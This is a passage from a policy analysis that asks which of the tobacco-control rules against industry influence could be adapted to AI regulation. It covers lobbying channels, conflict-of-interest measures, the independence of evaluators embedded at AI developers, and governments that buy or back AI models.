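A limit on meetings would mainly affect AI companies' direct advocacy, leaving several other important channels of influence open. In the 17 interviews, experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider (15 interviews). Direct advocacy came next (13), followed by influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). Under such a limit, a company could still fund university laboratories, tell journalists that regulation will let China win, or withhold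 its test results.

A limit on meetings would not stop the super PACs either. The preferred measure in the tobacco guidelines, a ban on the industry's political donations, would be hard to copy in the United States, where a 2010 Supreme Court decision protects the super PACs' spending. Disclosure is more realistic and would still be an improvement because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), some of the money on the Anthropic-linked side came from donors whose names are not public.

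The firewall would also have greater drawbacks for AI than it does for tobacco control. A health ministry can learn from hospital records that smoking kills, without a cigarette company's help, but an AI regulator needs to know what a model can do before its release, when only the developer has access to the model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies restrict access to data that policymakers need and have no obligation to publish their internal research. Critics of regulation see this dependence on companies as a reason to regulate less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant companies, which have their own interests in the outcome.

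In the public comments, universities and civil society groups cite more research than businesses do, which suggests that governments can get much of their general expertise from outside the industry. But universities cannot supply test results for models they have no access to. A government that refused all contact with developers would mainly lose access to these results, which it would need most for the most dangerous models.

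### Which tobacco rules would transfer

| Tobacco guideline | Would it transfer? | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hold necessary meetings openly | Yes | Publish who attended, which rule they discussed and what the company asked for. Keep dangerous technical details secret. |
| Declare and sell interests in the industry | Yes | Include stock options and shares in private companies. |
| Report plans to join the industry | Yes, but it is too weak | Add a paid waiting period for officials who write rules or judge test results. |
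| Give the industry no incentives | Yes, if other countries do the same | Offer no tax breaks or exemptions from safety rules to attract a developer. |
| Punish false information and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Cover test results, security failures and incidents. |
| Keep company staff off treaty delegations | Yes | Let company experts answer questions in recorded sessions. |
| Meet only when strictly necessary for regulation | Hardly | Separate technical testing from discussion of what the law should be. |
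| Reject partnerships and voluntary agreements | No | Accept agreements that give access to models, but not as a substitute for law. |

The rule on contact would fail because it exempts meetings that regulation requires. Tobacco regulation requires few of them, but AI regulation could require weekly calls between a developer's engineers and a safety institute. A ministry could therefore follow the rule and still meet developers often.

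Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to defend, because the government loses little information by adopting them. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in their articles, in which officials took conflicting roles in companies or the reverse. In four of these, an official held a stake in a company while in office. Wei and colleagues also heard that companies sometimes pay for technical posts inside government. A congressional office may badly need someone in such a post, but the government should pay the salary.

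A long ban on hiring from developers would make a safety institute depend even more on what companies told it, because many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. The institute could instead require new staff to sell their shares and bar them from decisions about their former employer for a year or two.

The rule against incentives matters most for relocation. If two countries compete for a developer's data centre, each may offer cheap electricity, a tax break or a promise of light regulation. A shared rule could at least forbid promises of light regulation. Governments would find it harder to give up tax breaks, because they want data centres for hospitals and universities as well as for training frontier models.

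### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The White House accord of the same month commits them, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, to internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Governments that strictly copied the tobacco guidelines would reject such voluntary arrangements. That would be a mistake, because an embedded evaluator may see a dangerous result months before the public does.

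Without such access, developers also control how fast the evidence appears, because they decide what outsiders can test. A regulator that waits for proof of danger may therefore wait a long time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares some calls for more evidence before regulation with the "deny and delay" tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

But access can also make the evaluator dependent. Suppose an audit firm earns US$10 million a year, US$4 million of it from one developer. If it reports that the developer's new model is unsafe, it may lose 40% of its income to a more lenient rival. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators for AI, acknowledges that these regulators might help AI companies cheat on the government's goals because they want those companies as clients.

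Evaluators' independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and who sees their findings first. A government could charge every large developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the evaluators itself. It could let evaluators report a serious danger directly to the safety institute without the company's permission, and bar them from working for the company for a time after the evaluation. A company would still have to protect its trade secrets, but it should not be able to use a confidentiality clause to hide a danger.

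The government or the evaluators should also choose the tests. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies often promote measures that miss the larger harm. An evaluator with full access to a model could still produce a reassuring report if the company chose the questions.

Even honest reports need a regulator that can act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco's history to argue that companies should be open about their internal risk assessments, but it warns that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding. Under the voluntary arrangements, a developer that dislikes its evaluators' findings could presumably end their access. A law requiring access would remove that threat and let officials keep more distance from the companies.

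### Governments that buy or back AI

Governments also have their own reasons to want weak rules. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government "a gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation. In Europe, lobbyists have appealed to national interests to get milder rules for local developers, as Mistral's supporters did in France.

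A government that backs an AI developer has a conflict of interest like that of a state that owns a cigarette company, as China does, though usually a milder one. It may weaken a safety rule because its army wants the model, even if no company asks it to. A rule that keeps companies out of policymaking can't prevent that. Such an interest doesn't always make a government lenient, however. In June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

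The tobacco guidelines' advice to separate policymaking from the management of a state tobacco company is more useful for AI. The ministry that buys or subsidises models should not appoint the evaluators, set the danger thresholds or edit the safety institute's reports. The institute would need its own budget and a director whom that ministry could not dismiss.

The separation would protect the institute's finding, but a government could still buy a model that its own institute had found dangerous. Under a treaty, protecting the finding would still be valuable, because other members could read it and demand that the government explain the purchase.
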